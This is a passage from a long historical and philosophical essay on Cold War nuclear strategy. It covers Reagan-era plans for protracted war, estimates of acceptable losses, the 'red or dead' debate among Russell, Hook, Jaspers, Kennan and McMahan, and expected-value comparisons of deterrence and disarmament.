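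Under President Ronald Reagan, secret plans and public statements diverged further. Richard Halloran, who revealed the plans in The New York Times, recounts this in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008). In March 1982 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, signed five-year guidance for the armed forces. Under the guidance, the United States "must prevail" in a long nuclear war and force the Soviet Union to end the fighting on terms favourable to the United States. That month Reagan told reporters he did not believe such a war could have winners. In April he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he signed a directive to develop the ability to sustain a protracted nuclear conflict.

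After Halloran's report caused an uproar, Weinberger wrote to 70 newspapers and magazines to deny that the administration was planning to wage a long nuclear war. He saw no contradiction between this denial and the administration's plans, because he thought the Soviet Union had to know that American forces could survive repeated attacks and keep responding. He remarked that any secretary of defense who planned not to prevail "ought to be impeached", but he also wrote that nuclear war would be an absolute catastrophe with no winners.

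His defence is reasonable up to a point, since a city can prepare for an earthquake without wanting one. But preparing for a nuclear war, unlike preparing for an earthquake, might make it more likely. The historian Theodore Draper, who debated Weinberger in print, warned in a 1983 lecture published in The New York Review of Books that plans for controlled and limited wars tempted leaders to use weapons that should only deter. He advised judging governments by their weapons and doctrine rather than by what they said.

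Judged that way, the American government had always intended to be able to fight. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, doubted that the military had ever endorsed mutual assured destruction. "Our philosophy has always been counterforce," he said, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. Counterforce means targeting the enemy's weapons, which does not imply a willingness to lose any particular number of people. Halloran lists six nuclear objectives from the 1982 guidance, including limiting damage to the United States and its allies, but none specified how much damage would be acceptable.

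Some officers who would have had to carry out these plans did not believe in them. General David Jones, who retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1982, saw little chance that a nuclear war would stay limited or last long, and warned that preparing for a protracted one could become a "bottomless pit" for money. Fred Iklé, who had supervised the drafting of the guidance, told Halloran that nobody discussing the subject really knew what he was talking about, because nobody had any experience of it.

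European governments also relied on plans that could cause greater losses than they could imagine bearing. In 1955, NATO held an exercise to study the effects of using small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Draper reports that if 268 bombs fell on German soil, at least 1.5 million people would die and another 3.5 million would be wounded in less than three days. After another exercise in 1960, Helmut Schmidt, a future West German chancellor, protested that keeping such a policy was inconceivable, but NATO kept it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that the European allies had preferred it to facing their weakness in conventional forces. They had accepted the threat in the hope that nobody would ever carry it out, which is different from deciding that the deaths would be worthwhile.

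### What officials told Robert Scheer

Some politicians and officials used less guarded language than appears in the documents. Robert Scheer, a reporter for the Los Angeles Times, recorded conversations with them and quoted from the recordings in his book *With Enough Shovels* (1982). The quotations shocked many readers, and some have since been repeated without their context.

The most famous remark came from George Bush, who was running for president in January 1980. Scheer reprints the transcript in *George H.W. Bush’s Entitlement Cool*. He suggested that small differences in strategic forces hardly mattered once each side could destroy the other many times over. Bush replied that this made some sense if you believed nobody could win a nuclear exchange, but he did not believe that. When Scheer asked how anyone could win, Bush listed the survival of command systems and industry, the protection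 of "a percentage of your citizens", and the ability to do more damage than the enemy.

Scheer then asked whether he meant that 5 percent would survive, or 2 percent. Bush said that more than that would survive, even if both sides fired everything they had. He also called the idea of a winner "ugly" when he attributed it to Soviet planners, and said that American forces should serve as a deterrent. But he had plainly said that a country could win. When a reporter asked about the remark during the 1984 campaign, Bush answered that he had been misquoted and had never thought so. The tape showed that the quotation was accurate, and the Los Angeles Times printed the passage again.

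Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official responsible for research on strategic weapons, gave Scheer the title of his book. Jones thought that people could survive fallout by digging holes and covering them with about three feet of earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around," he said, "everybody's going to make it." Halloran writes that Jones expected the country to recover in two to four years, but the fuller quotation in The New York Review of Books contains three estimates:

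| Preparation | Jones's estimate of recovery |
|---|---|
| None | A couple of generations, probably more, with half the population dead |
| Shelter for people only | 6 to 8 years |
| Shelter for people and industry | 2 to 4 years |

Jones's forecast for a country without preparation was about as pessimistic as Kahn's table. His optimism depended on a programme to protect factories as well as people, which the United States had not built. Halloran notes that Jones's remark did not reflect mainstream thinking in the Pentagon. The remark shows that someone with such views could hold a senior job there, but not that the government had adopted them.

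### Would Soviet and Chinese leaders accept more?

American strategists often claimed that Soviet leaders would tolerate losses that Americans would not. If so, the United States needed many more weapons to deter the Soviet Union.

Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen made a careful version of this argument at RAND in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959). They were answering people who thought that a small American force, able to kill about 10 million Russians, would be enough. Ten million was about a twentieth of the Soviet population, and less than half of the wartime losses from which the country had recovered. They argued that deterrence depends on the alternatives, not that Soviet leaders would take such a loss lightly. In a severe crisis, Soviet leaders who believed that the United States was about to strike first and kill as many as 150 million people might decide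 to attack and accept the loss of 10 million. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that, to be safe, the United States had to threaten many times that many deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation.

Soviet leaders would not have to be unusually callous to reason this way. An American president who was sure that a devastating attack was coming might do the same. This reasoning also supports Kahn's warning against making Soviet leaders too anxious.

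In his 1977 article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who later joined Reagan's staff, attributed the difference to Soviet history and doctrine. He wrote that the Soviet Union could lose every city of a million people or more, with no survivors, and still suffer fewer casualties than it had by 1945, provided that its essential officials survived. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, who had seen bombed cities, thought Pipes had no idea what the destruction of one was like.

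Like Kahn in his table, Pipes counts only the dead. His inference is even weaker than his arithmetic, because people who have survived a terrible war may be more willing to risk another or more determined to avoid one. Gray saw this difficulty and denied that he was simply projecting Soviet losses in past wars onto a future one. He claimed that the Soviet state cared little about individual suffering, having killed close to 20 million of its own people in the 1920s and 1930s, and knew that it could survive the loss of 20 to 40 million. Even so, he did not think that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war or were likely to risk one for gain, and he said it would be wrong to call them confident of winning.

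Reason's 1981 book review, *Soviet Realism*, was less careful. It described Soviet civil defence as intended to limit civilian deaths to between 5 and 8 percent of the population, "or about 10 million people", but those percentages of the Soviet Union's roughly 265 million people come to between 13 and 21 million. This was what Soviet planners hoped to achieve. American government studies, according to OTA, put Soviet deaths at 50 to 100 million if people stayed where they were. Aiming to keep losses to 10 or 20 million does not show that the Soviet government would have accepted them, and American strategists proposed almost the same figure for their own country.

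The Chinese leader Mao Zedong made the most extreme statement. At a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957, he said that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. If half died, he said, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and within some years there would be 2.7 billion people again. He reasoned as Kahn did, but from the communist side, describing an enormous loss followed by a recovery and a better political system.

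Mao may have meant it, but he also had reasons to exaggerate. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, and a leader who seems not to fear the bomb is harder to threaten with it. He was also urging the Soviet Union to be bolder towards the United States. Wohlstetter and Rowen expected that deterring China would require threatening a very different level of loss. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades, which suggests that its government was not eager to sacrifice half of mankind for socialism.

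### What leaders did

McGeorge Bundy thought that arguments about acceptable losses bore no relation to how leaders made decisions. He had been national security adviser to Kennedy, including during the Berlin and Cuba crises, and then to Lyndon Johnson. In "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 article in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that think-tank analysts could set acceptable damage at tens of millions of lives because they lived in an unreal world. He argued that any political leader, American or Soviet, would recognise a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as "a catastrophic blunder", and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster without precedent in history.

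Bundy knew better than almost anyone what American leaders had felt, but he could only infer what Soviet leaders felt. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports his view of both. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and, by Nitze's definition, would probably have won a war. But Kennedy rejected advice to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island, promised not to invade it and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, even though his country had survived heavy losses in the Second World War. Gray could answer that Khrushchev retreated because he was weaker, and that may be true. But it would mean that the prospect of enormous losses had deterred him, as it would have deterred an American.

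Bundy's argument is strongest against the idea that a leader would knowingly trade cities for a political gain. It is less useful for judging whether leaders would risk losing them. Khrushchev risked war when he sent missiles to Cuba, and Kennedy risked it again when he stopped Soviet ships at sea instead of tolerating the missiles. Neither man would have chosen to lose a single city, yet both accepted some chance of losing many. Brodie thought this possibility also kept leaders careful. In a 1973 passage that Draper quotes, he observed that deterrence works well partly because people fear it might fail in a confrontation.

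At their first meeting, in Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and that neither country would seek military superiority. On its own, the statement about nuclear war proves little about American plans, since Reagan had used the same words in 1982, a month before he ordered preparations for a protracted war. It was more significant in 1985 because a Soviet leader joined him in rejecting the belief, which Pipes had attributed to Moscow, that a nuclear war could be won.

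Large cuts in nuclear weapons came as the Cold War ended. Nitze, who had explained in 1956 what winning a nuclear war would mean, helped bring them about as a member of Reagan's administration. The war plans remained in place after the cuts were agreed, and Arms Control Wonk notes that the United States still deploys enough warheads to cover its list of targets.

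## Was Soviet domination worse than nuclear war?

Whether tens of millions of deaths were worth accepting depended on what they would prevent. Strategists studied nuclear war in detail, but few described life under Soviet domination or asked how long it would last. Philosophers, journalists and politicians argued about these questions instead, usually as a choice between "red or dead", a popular phrase for communist rule or nuclear war.

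### Bertrand Russell's two answers

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell answered both yes and no within 13 years. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote in the magazine *Cavalcade* that he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He was thinking of the Soviet Union, after reports of its soldiers' crimes in eastern Germany and of mass deportations from Poland. He wanted a new confederation of nations, and thought war would be justified if the Soviet Union refused to join.

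In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, Douglas Lackey (1984) finds a utilitarian argument behind this proposal, one that judges policies by the total good and harm they do. Russell expected the Soviet Union to build atomic bombs within a few years, after which a war between two nuclear powers would be likely. The argument was that a small, one-sided nuclear war now would be less terrible than an immense, two-sided one later. In January 1948 he wrote that if matters came to a head in the next year or two, the war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". That year he also said that "anything is better than submission" to communist dictatorship, according to Time's *Billets Doux from Bertie*.

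Ray Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. Other scholars call his position a conditional threat, which Russell hoped would never be carried out. When an interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he would really have used the bombs if the Soviet Union had refused, he said he would.

Russell badly misjudged the war he was recommending. Lackey points out that the United States had only two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than 50 in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. An official 1949 report concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not stop the Soviet army from moving west. Lackey thinks the likely result would have been a massacre of Russian civilians followed by a Soviet occupation of Western Europe, so Russell's plan could have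 led to both the war and the domination it was meant to prevent.

By 1958 Russell had changed sides. Christianity Today (1958), an American evangelical magazine that found his view appalling, quoted a report that he and the writer Philip Toynbee expected nuclear disarmament to lead to communist domination but preferred that to the prospect of nuclear war. In May, Russell published an article called "Why I Changed My Mind".

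The biggest change was in the weapons. By 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb as well as an atomic one. In 1954 the United States exploded a bomb as powerful as 15 million tons of TNT, which contaminated more than 1,500 square miles of the Pacific. A war could no longer be one-sided, and Russell had come to fear that it might kill everyone.

The Soviet government had changed too. Stalin died in 1953, and Russell thought that even the worst tyrannies could soften. In his debate with the American philosopher Sidney Hook, he pointed out that Genghis Khan had been as bad as Stalin, yet his grandson Kublai Khan was a civilised ruler.

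Russell's two answers are therefore more consistent than they look. A person can prefer a short war with a few dozen atomic bombs to rule by Nazis, and also prefer rule by Stalin's successors to a war with thousands of hydrogen bombs. But his remark that anything was better than submission cannot be reconciled in this way, because he made no exception for a war that killed everyone.

### Sidney Hook's replies

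Hook was a former Marxist who had become one of communism's fiercest critics. He debated Russell in *The New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine of the American left, from April to July 1958. He did not think survival was the highest good. The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) records his best-known line on the subject, that choosing life as a jackal over death as a lion is right only "for jackals, not men".

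That line only persuades people who already agree with it. Hook (1962) gave more practical arguments in *Partisan Review*, in a symposium called *The Cold War and the West*. He warned that surrender might leave the West "both Red and Dead". Once China had nuclear weapons, its communists might show Moscow less restraint than the West had, and people in the West could then die in a war between communist powers despite having surrendered.

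Hook was right that communist governments might fight each other. Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. Accepting Soviet domination was therefore a less reliable way to avoid nuclear war than Russell's choice suggested, though disarming might still have reduced the risk of war.

Hook also denied that the West could submit now and free itself later. He argued that resistance movements under Hitler had counted on free or hostile countries outside his empire, and a world under communist rule would have none. The secret police would set up false resistance groups to find the real ones. Worst of all, a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. Hook imagined that the people who had once urged disarmament would then urge the fighters to surrender to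 save the women and children.

The third argument was that nobody faced a choice between war and surrender. The two sides had lived for years under a balance of terror, which might continue until they agreed on disarmament with inspections. Hook was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He thought Soviet leaders wanted to avoid one because they expected to win without it.

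Several contributors to the symposium agreed that the choice between red and dead was false, including some who feared the bomb much more than Hook did. One of them thought nuclear war far more likely than a communist takeover, and doubted that Western values would survive a hydrogen-bomb war. Another would gladly have accepted the risks of nuclear disarmament over the existing dangers. A third argued that unilateral disarmament was the quickest way to make the choice real.

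Even if the choice between nuclear war and Soviet domination is a false one, governments still need to compare the two. When one policy carries a higher risk of war and another a higher risk of domination, a government cannot choose sensibly between them without some view of which outcome is worse, and by how much. Hook defended his own view by appealing to the memory of the people who had died fighting Hitler. He wrote that if fear of nuclear war justified giving in, those people could ask why anyone had expected them to die fighting evils that others now found tolerable.

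Many who died fighting Hitler did so to protect people who would live after them. Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in the 1950s that the old choice between liberty and death no longer makes sense when a war could end human life altogether. Hook replied that predicting the end of all life was "the sheerest dogmatism". Brian Martin's later work on extinction supported Hook on this, and Arendt's objection is much weaker against a war that most people would survive.

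### A life worth saving

In a 1958 book, translated into English as *The Future of Mankind*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers described two threats to humanity. The bomb could destroy all life, and totalitarian rule could destroy the freedom that makes life worth living. He thought free life was worth more than mere existence, so people might be justified in fighting for freedom even if it risked the existence of mankind.

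Jaspers wrote from experience. He and his Jewish wife had lived through the Nazi years in Heidelberg with poison ready in case the police came for her, but American soldiers arrived first. The couple's history gives some support to each side of the argument. They had thought death better than deportation, but for 12 years they had also thought life under Hitler worth continuing, and a foreign army had freed them.

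George Kennan, the American diplomat who had first proposed containing Soviet power, came to the opposite conclusion. In BBC radio lectures in 1957, he said that if the future held nothing better than one humiliating defensive device after another, he would be tempted to join those who wanted to give up the bomb and trust in God and the enemy's common sense. By *The Nuclear Delusion* (1982), he was writing that no issue between the United States and the Soviet Union could conceivably be worth a nuclear war. He also believed that no generation had the right to risk everything it had inherited, and owed to its successors, over its own political quarrels.

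Kennan knew how bad Soviet rule could be, because he had watched it from the embassy in Moscow during Stalin's purges. He and Jaspers disagreed mainly about who was entitled to make the sacrifice. Someone who says his own life would not be worth living without freedom may well be right about himself, but Jaspers applied that conclusion to everyone else too, including people who already had no freedom and went on living.

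### The Senate bans studies of surrender

American politicians rarely argued about this, because almost anyone in Washington who was heard considering surrender would have suffered politically. In August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired brigadier general who wrote for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that research organisations working for the Defense Department were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack. He added that one of them was studying when surrender would be better than continuing a war already lost.

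In *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (American Diplomacy, 2004), the historian Jerry Sweeney describes the uproar that followed. President Eisenhower was reportedly furious. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia (no relation to the philosopher) proposed a ban on federal funding for studies of "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender. The ban, whose text appears in FindLaw's *Study or plan of surrender; use of appropriations*, also covered the salary of any official who commissioned such a study.

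Several senators thought the amendment foolish. One asked whether the Senate would also forbid the president to paint the White House green if a newspaper said he planned to. Another wondered whether the ban would cover the kind of surrender American troops had made at Corregidor in 1942. Two senators pointed out that voting against it would look like a willingness to discuss terms, but voting for it would imply that the government had been studying surrender. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, spent a night pleading with Russell to withdraw it but failed to persuade him. It passed 88 to 2 and is still in the United States Code, though Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 407* notes that its section number has changed.

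Sweeney believes no surrender study ever existed, and that senators had misunderstood *Strategic Surrender*, a mostly historical book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND. Phillips, in *More About Strategic Surrender*, insisted he had meant a different study, by an organisation he did not name. A Pentagon official had told senators that part of a larger study of all-out war examined when either country might be forced to surrender. This fits Phillips's account better than Sweeney's. Phillips also reported that the organisation's director doubted whether the country could survive and fight on after an attack that killed 40 million people. Kahn would soon estimate, in his table, that recovery from the same number of deaths would take 20 years.

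During the debate, two senators said that it was better to be destroyed than to surrender, and nobody contradicted them. This is good evidence that surrender was taboo, but poor evidence of what 88 senators believed, since many of them had plainly voted out of embarrassment. The government could pay for estimates of how many Americans would die in a war, but the Senate had barred it from paying anyone to work out when surrender would be better. Philip Green's complaint that Kahn never analysed surrender was fair, but by then federal money was not available for that work.

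### What the public preferred

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, British Gallup asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31 percent chose Red, 21 percent chose nuclear war, and 48 percent refused to answer. Only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war.

Americans seem to have felt very differently. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition about civil defence, reports that 82 percent of Americans polled during the same crisis preferred nuclear war to communism. The exhibition doesn't name the pollster or quote the question, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The gap between the two countries could come partly from wording, since *Time* called the British question loaded and a rhyming slogan is easy to reject.

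The Americans did not expect to come through such a war unharmed either. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis, Gallup asked them to suppose that an all-out nuclear war had begun, and then asked, "What do you think your own chances would be of living through it?" Five percent said very good, 37 percent said 50-50, and 52 percent said poor. In Britain in 1961, 3 percent thought they had a good chance of surviving. If the 82 percent figure is anywhere near right, many Americans who said they preferred war must have expected to die in it.

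People could answer a pollster without facing the consequences of their choice, and in 1961 an answer was also a way to declare loyalty. The British refusals may be the most thoughtful responses in the three polls. Even a sincere answer would settle little, because it expresses only a preference about the respondent's own life or country, and most of the people a nuclear war would have killed lived elsewhere.

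### McMahan's comparison

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the philosopher Jeff McMahan thought "red or dead" was far too narrow a question if it meant only what one person would prefer, or what would be better for one country. He argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for people in the United States and its allies, for people in the rest of the world, and for future generations, so preventing it was much more important than preventing Soviet domination. After also considering the odds of each outcome, he concluded that unilateral nuclear disarmament, with strong conventional defences, would be better than the existing policy of deterrence.

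He began with the West, where he expected a nuclear war to kill most people because he doubted that it could stay limited. Most of those killed would have found life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already under it did, so war would clearly have been worse for them.

Some people might prefer death to Soviet domination. McMahan answered that they could still choose death under Soviet domination, but that a nuclear war would give no choice to people who wanted to live. Russell had made a similar point in his exchange with Hook. Anyone who defends nuclear war in the name of liberty therefore has to explain why people who would rather die should decide for those who would rather live.

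This is a strong reply to people who say they personally would rather die. It does not quite answer Jaspers, whose claim was about what human life is for, and it treats the wish to die as if it concerned only the person who has it. Suicide would not help a mother who would accept death to keep her children free, because it would leave them under the regime, though a nuclear war would probably kill them too.

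McMahan cited the military historian Michael Howard, who argued that any government able to rule the survivors of a nuclear war in the United States would be inescapably authoritarian. The survivors would have lost the political freedom their country had fought for, and would be living among radioactive ruins. The difference between East and West would seem almost insignificant to them compared with the difference between life before and after the war.

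Howard's argument is convincing for a very large attack. OTA's account supports it, since recovery would require rationing, confiscated stocks and armed protection of property. The argument is weaker for an attack on missile bases that left most cities standing. Britain censored newspapers and directed workers to factories during the Second World War, but restored most of its freedoms within a few years of the peace.

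McMahan's picture of Soviet rule, which he extrapolated from Eastern Europe in the early 1980s, also needs testing. John Kenneth White, in *Seeing Red*, reports a 1983 survey in which 91 percent of Americans agreed that people in a communist country risked jail for speaking their minds, and 75 percent agreed that they always had to fear the police. Much of this was true, but it does not mean that Poles or Hungarians would have been better off dead.

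Stalin's rule is a harder case. Colin Gray estimated that the Soviet state killed close to 20 million of its own people in the 1920s and 1930s, or about one in eight, though many historians would put the number lower. If a conquered United States had suffered at that rate, more than 20 million Americans might have died, about as many as in a nuclear war in which Kahn's shelters had limited the deaths. McMahan conceded that the Soviet Union might also use a few nuclear weapons to force a surrender. His claim about the West therefore holds for a large war, but it could fail if the choice was between a small war and the worst kind of domination.

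A small war would still have killed many people outside the West. McMahan thought it beyond dispute that the Soviet Union and its allies would suffer far more from such a war than from a Soviet victory without one. He was more careful about neutral countries. He thought war would obviously be worse for them if fallout and other effects killed most of their people. If the effects were milder, he thought the upheaval would still probably produce governments as repressive as those in Eastern Europe.

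Many people in these countries also had little freedom to lose. McMahan asked readers whether they would rather be a dissident in Poland or have been one in Iran under the Shah, a dictator backed by the United States. He admitted that nobody could say with confidence what a Soviet-dominated world would be like, but he only needed to show that famine and collapse would be worse for Indians or Brazilians than Soviet domination. He wrote the essay in 1983, before scientists published the theory of nuclear winter, and later added a note that the theory had strengthened his case.

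### People who do not yet exist

McMahan thought the most distinctive part of his claim was the third, about future generations. One objection to it was that people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, concern for our descendants gives us a reason to spare them Soviet rule, but no reason to make sure they exist.

He answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change whom people met and married, and when they had children. A child conceived at a different time is a different child, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without Soviet domination. If their lives were worth living, they could not say it had made them worse off.

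Any reason to spare later generations from Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, namely that a world with freer people is better even though they would be different people. But McMahan argued that once we care about the future in this impersonal way, it must matter more that people with worthwhile lives exist at all than that they live free of Soviet rule, "especially since Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever".

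He also supported this by arguing from a case almost everyone agrees on, that it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery. The best explanation is that being born would be bad for the child. If being born can harm a miserable person, it can also benefit a happy one. Since we have some moral reason to benefit people, we have some reason to bring happy people into existence.

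People usually resist this by arguing that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, which would allow us to leave happy people unborn. McMahan replied with the example of a policy that makes present people slightly richer and the distant future much poorer. The policy would also change who was born, so it would not make anyone in the future worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people still think it would be wrong.

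McMahan saw that his argument had an awkward consequence. If only the number of happy lives mattered, failing to settle a second planet could be as bad as letting humanity die out on this one, because each would deny life to about the same number of people. Hardly anyone believes that. McMahan's explanation was that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of living people's work, since so much of that work depends on someone continuing it.

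At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war, since it contains nearly all the deaths. The world population was then about 4.8 billion, so that war would have killed about 4.75 billion people, and killing everyone would have added only about 48 million.

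Parfit believed that the difference between 99 and 100 percent was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion, so most of human history might still lie ahead. All of that future would be lost if nobody survived, but 48 million survivors and their descendants might eventually rebuild what the war had destroyed.

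This comparison makes the chance of extinction enormously important, but it also weakens part of McMahan's case. He claimed that war would be worse for future generations even if it killed far fewer than everyone, because fewer people would live afterwards and their lives would be worse. If humanity recovered within a few centuries, that loss would be tiny beside the one Parfit described. A tyranny that never ended could be the greater loss, since it would affect everyone who came later, and this is where Jaspers's position is strongest. A long future makes a permanent disaster much worse, so it matters a great deal whether Soviet domination would have been permanent.

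### Would Soviet rule have lasted?

Soviet control of Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up two years later, all without a major war. Few people had expected this. White cites a June 1989 poll in which two-thirds of Americans disagreed that "communism is dying out". McMahan had remarked, almost in passing, that Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever, and that remark now looks well judged.

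Kennan wrote even earlier, in 1947, that Soviet power probably carried the seeds of its own decay. But he expected it to decay while the United States held firm and kept up the pressure, and this is the main reason the Soviet collapse in 1991 does not settle the argument. The Soviet Union that collapsed had failed to dominate the West. It had spent 40 years in an arms race with a richer rival, and its citizens could compare their lives with those of people beyond its borders. Hook had noticed in 1962 how much the Soviet government spent on jamming foreign broadcasts. In the summer of 1989, East Germans began leaving for the West through Hungary. Under worldwide Soviet rule, people would have had no foreign broadcasts to hear and no country outside Soviet control to flee to.

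Some of the causes of the collapse were internal, however, and might have operated anyway. The planned economy was stagnating, and many nations inside the Soviet Union wanted to leave. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save the governments of Eastern Europe. A different leader might have used the army, as China's leaders did against protesters in Beijing that June. Communist parties also kept power in Vietnam, Cuba and North Korea, so decay was not inevitable even in a world with free countries.

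Hook's nuclear ultimatum is hard to test. The nearest case is Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union fought for nearly ten years against guerrillas who had no nuclear weapons. It never threatened to use its own against them, and it left in 1989 without defeating them. But the guerrillas had weapons from the United States and bases in Pakistan, the kind of outside help that Hook said would no longer exist.

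A world empire would also have been much harder to run than the one that failed. McMahan thought the Soviet Union would face insurmountable problems controlling the United States, a large country whose people were united in hating communism. Hook's arguments are in tension here. If Moscow and Beijing were likely to fight over what they had won, no single government would have ruled the world forever, although that fight might have become the nuclear war that surrender was supposed to avoid.

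Permanent domination was therefore possible but, on the evidence, unlikely. Domination lasting two or three generations is more plausible, and it would have been terrible to accept. Poland was under Soviet domination for about 45 years, slightly less than the 50 years Kahn estimated the American economy would need to recover from a war with 80 million dead. Poland's population grew from about 24 million to 38 million over that period, and in June 1989 Poles voted the communists out.

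## What happens to the argument when probabilities are counted?

Even if nuclear war would have been worse than Soviet domination, as McMahan argued, a government could not choose a policy on that basis alone, because no policy led with certainty to either outcome. A small increase in the chance of war might be worth accepting for a large decrease in the chance of domination. To judge how small and how large, a government had to count probabilities as well as losses.

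The standard method is to compare expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In a note to his article on immoral risks, Lackey illustrates the idea with a sadistic dictator who offers 100 people a choice. He will either draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or draw a number from 0 to 99 and execute all of them if it is 54. Either way, each person has a 1 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. Someone who cares only about surviving has little reason to prefer one draw to the other.

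### The break-even ratio

Let W be the loss from nuclear war and D the loss from domination, both measured against a peace in which neither happens. Compared with a more yielding policy, a firm one adds w to the probability of war and removes d from the probability of domination. It therefore adds w × W to the expected loss and takes away d × D. Firmness is better in expectation only if

d × D > w × W

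Dividing both sides by w × D gives

d / w > W / D

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If war is 10 times worse than domination, a firm policy must remove more than 10 percentage points of domination risk for every point of war risk it adds.

In the following example, yielding leaves a 30 percent chance of domination, and standing firm cuts it to 5 percent. Domination counts as a loss of 1 and war as a loss of 10.

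| Policy | Chance of war | Chance of domination | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 5% | 30% | 0.80 |
| Firm, adding 2 points of war risk | 7% | 5% | 0.75 |
| Firm, adding 3 points of war risk | 8% | 5% | 0.85 |

Cutting domination risk by 25 percentage points justifies adding up to 2.5 points of war risk, so an increase of 2 points is worth accepting and an increase of 3 is not. The initial 5 percent chance of war doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same 0.50 to every row.

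The ratio matters only when there is a trade-off, and people on both sides often denied that there was one. If Kennedy was right that weakness was the most likely path to war, w was negative, and firmness was better however bad war would be. *The Ethics of the Bomb* (Sinnott-Armstrong 1990) reports that some opponents of deterrence argued that Soviet leaders were paranoid rather than expansionist, so American disarmament would probably not lead to domination. If they were right, d was close to zero, and no added risk of war was worth taking.

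Acheson did accept a trade-off over Berlin in 1961, though he refused to put numbers on it. Suppose, generously, that losing the city would have raised the chance of eventual Soviet domination by 20 percentage points, and that war was 10 times worse than domination. Even a programme certain to save Berlin would then have justified adding at most 2 percentage points to the risk of war. Acheson saw a "substantial possibility" of war, which most people would take to mean more than 2 percent. On these assumptions his advice fails the test. It could pass if he thought war was much less than 10 times as bad as domination, or if giving way would also have made war more likely.

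W depends heavily on whose deaths one counts. The next table is for someone who judges Soviet domination to be as bad as 20 million deaths. It uses Kahn's figures with and without shelters, Burr's estimates for the 1961 war plan, and the largest war in the 2022 famine study.

| Deaths counted in the war | Break-even ratio | Most added war risk that a 25-point cut in domination risk justifies |
|---|---|---|
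| 20 million Americans | 1 | 25 points |
| 80 million Americans | 4 | 6.3 points |
| 80 million Americans and 212 million people in the Soviet Union and China | 14.6 | 1.7 points |
| About 5.7 billion people, if everyone without food died | 285 | 0.09 points |

The first two rows show Kahn's case for shelters. By cutting American deaths from 80 million to 20 million, a shelter programme would have let a president run four times the risk of war for the same political gain. Most of that advantage disappears when Soviet and Chinese deaths are included, because the same shelters then lower the ratio only from 14.6 to 11.6. Anyone who counts the harm of war to foreigners should also count the harm domination would have done to them, which would lower the last two ratios.

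### Lackey's fifteen to one

In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), Lackey made a simpler comparison, based on lives. He estimated that the most likely kind of nuclear war under deterrence, in which both sides fire, would cause at least 15 times as many casualties as the most likely kind after unilateral American nuclear disarmament, in which the Soviet Union attacks a country that cannot fire back. If lives are the main test, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament. Lackey did not believe it was, and concluded that deterrence failed on utilitarian grounds.

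If the chance of war under deterrence was 2 percent, the chance of a Soviet attack after disarmament would have to exceed 30 percent, fifteen times as much, for deterrence to save lives. If the chance of war was above 6.7 percent, deterrence could not save lives at all, because fifteen times that chance is more than 100 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely war was under deterrence, and over what period.

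Lackey later compared that danger with driving. He supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many people as one nuclear winter. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that superpower deterrence would last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe. Most people would say no, and even a small yearly risk soon adds up. A 1 percent chance of war each year comes to about 26 percent over 30 years. But the risks of disarmament add up too, since a Soviet government that did not attack in the first year might do so in the tenth. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the same period for both policies.

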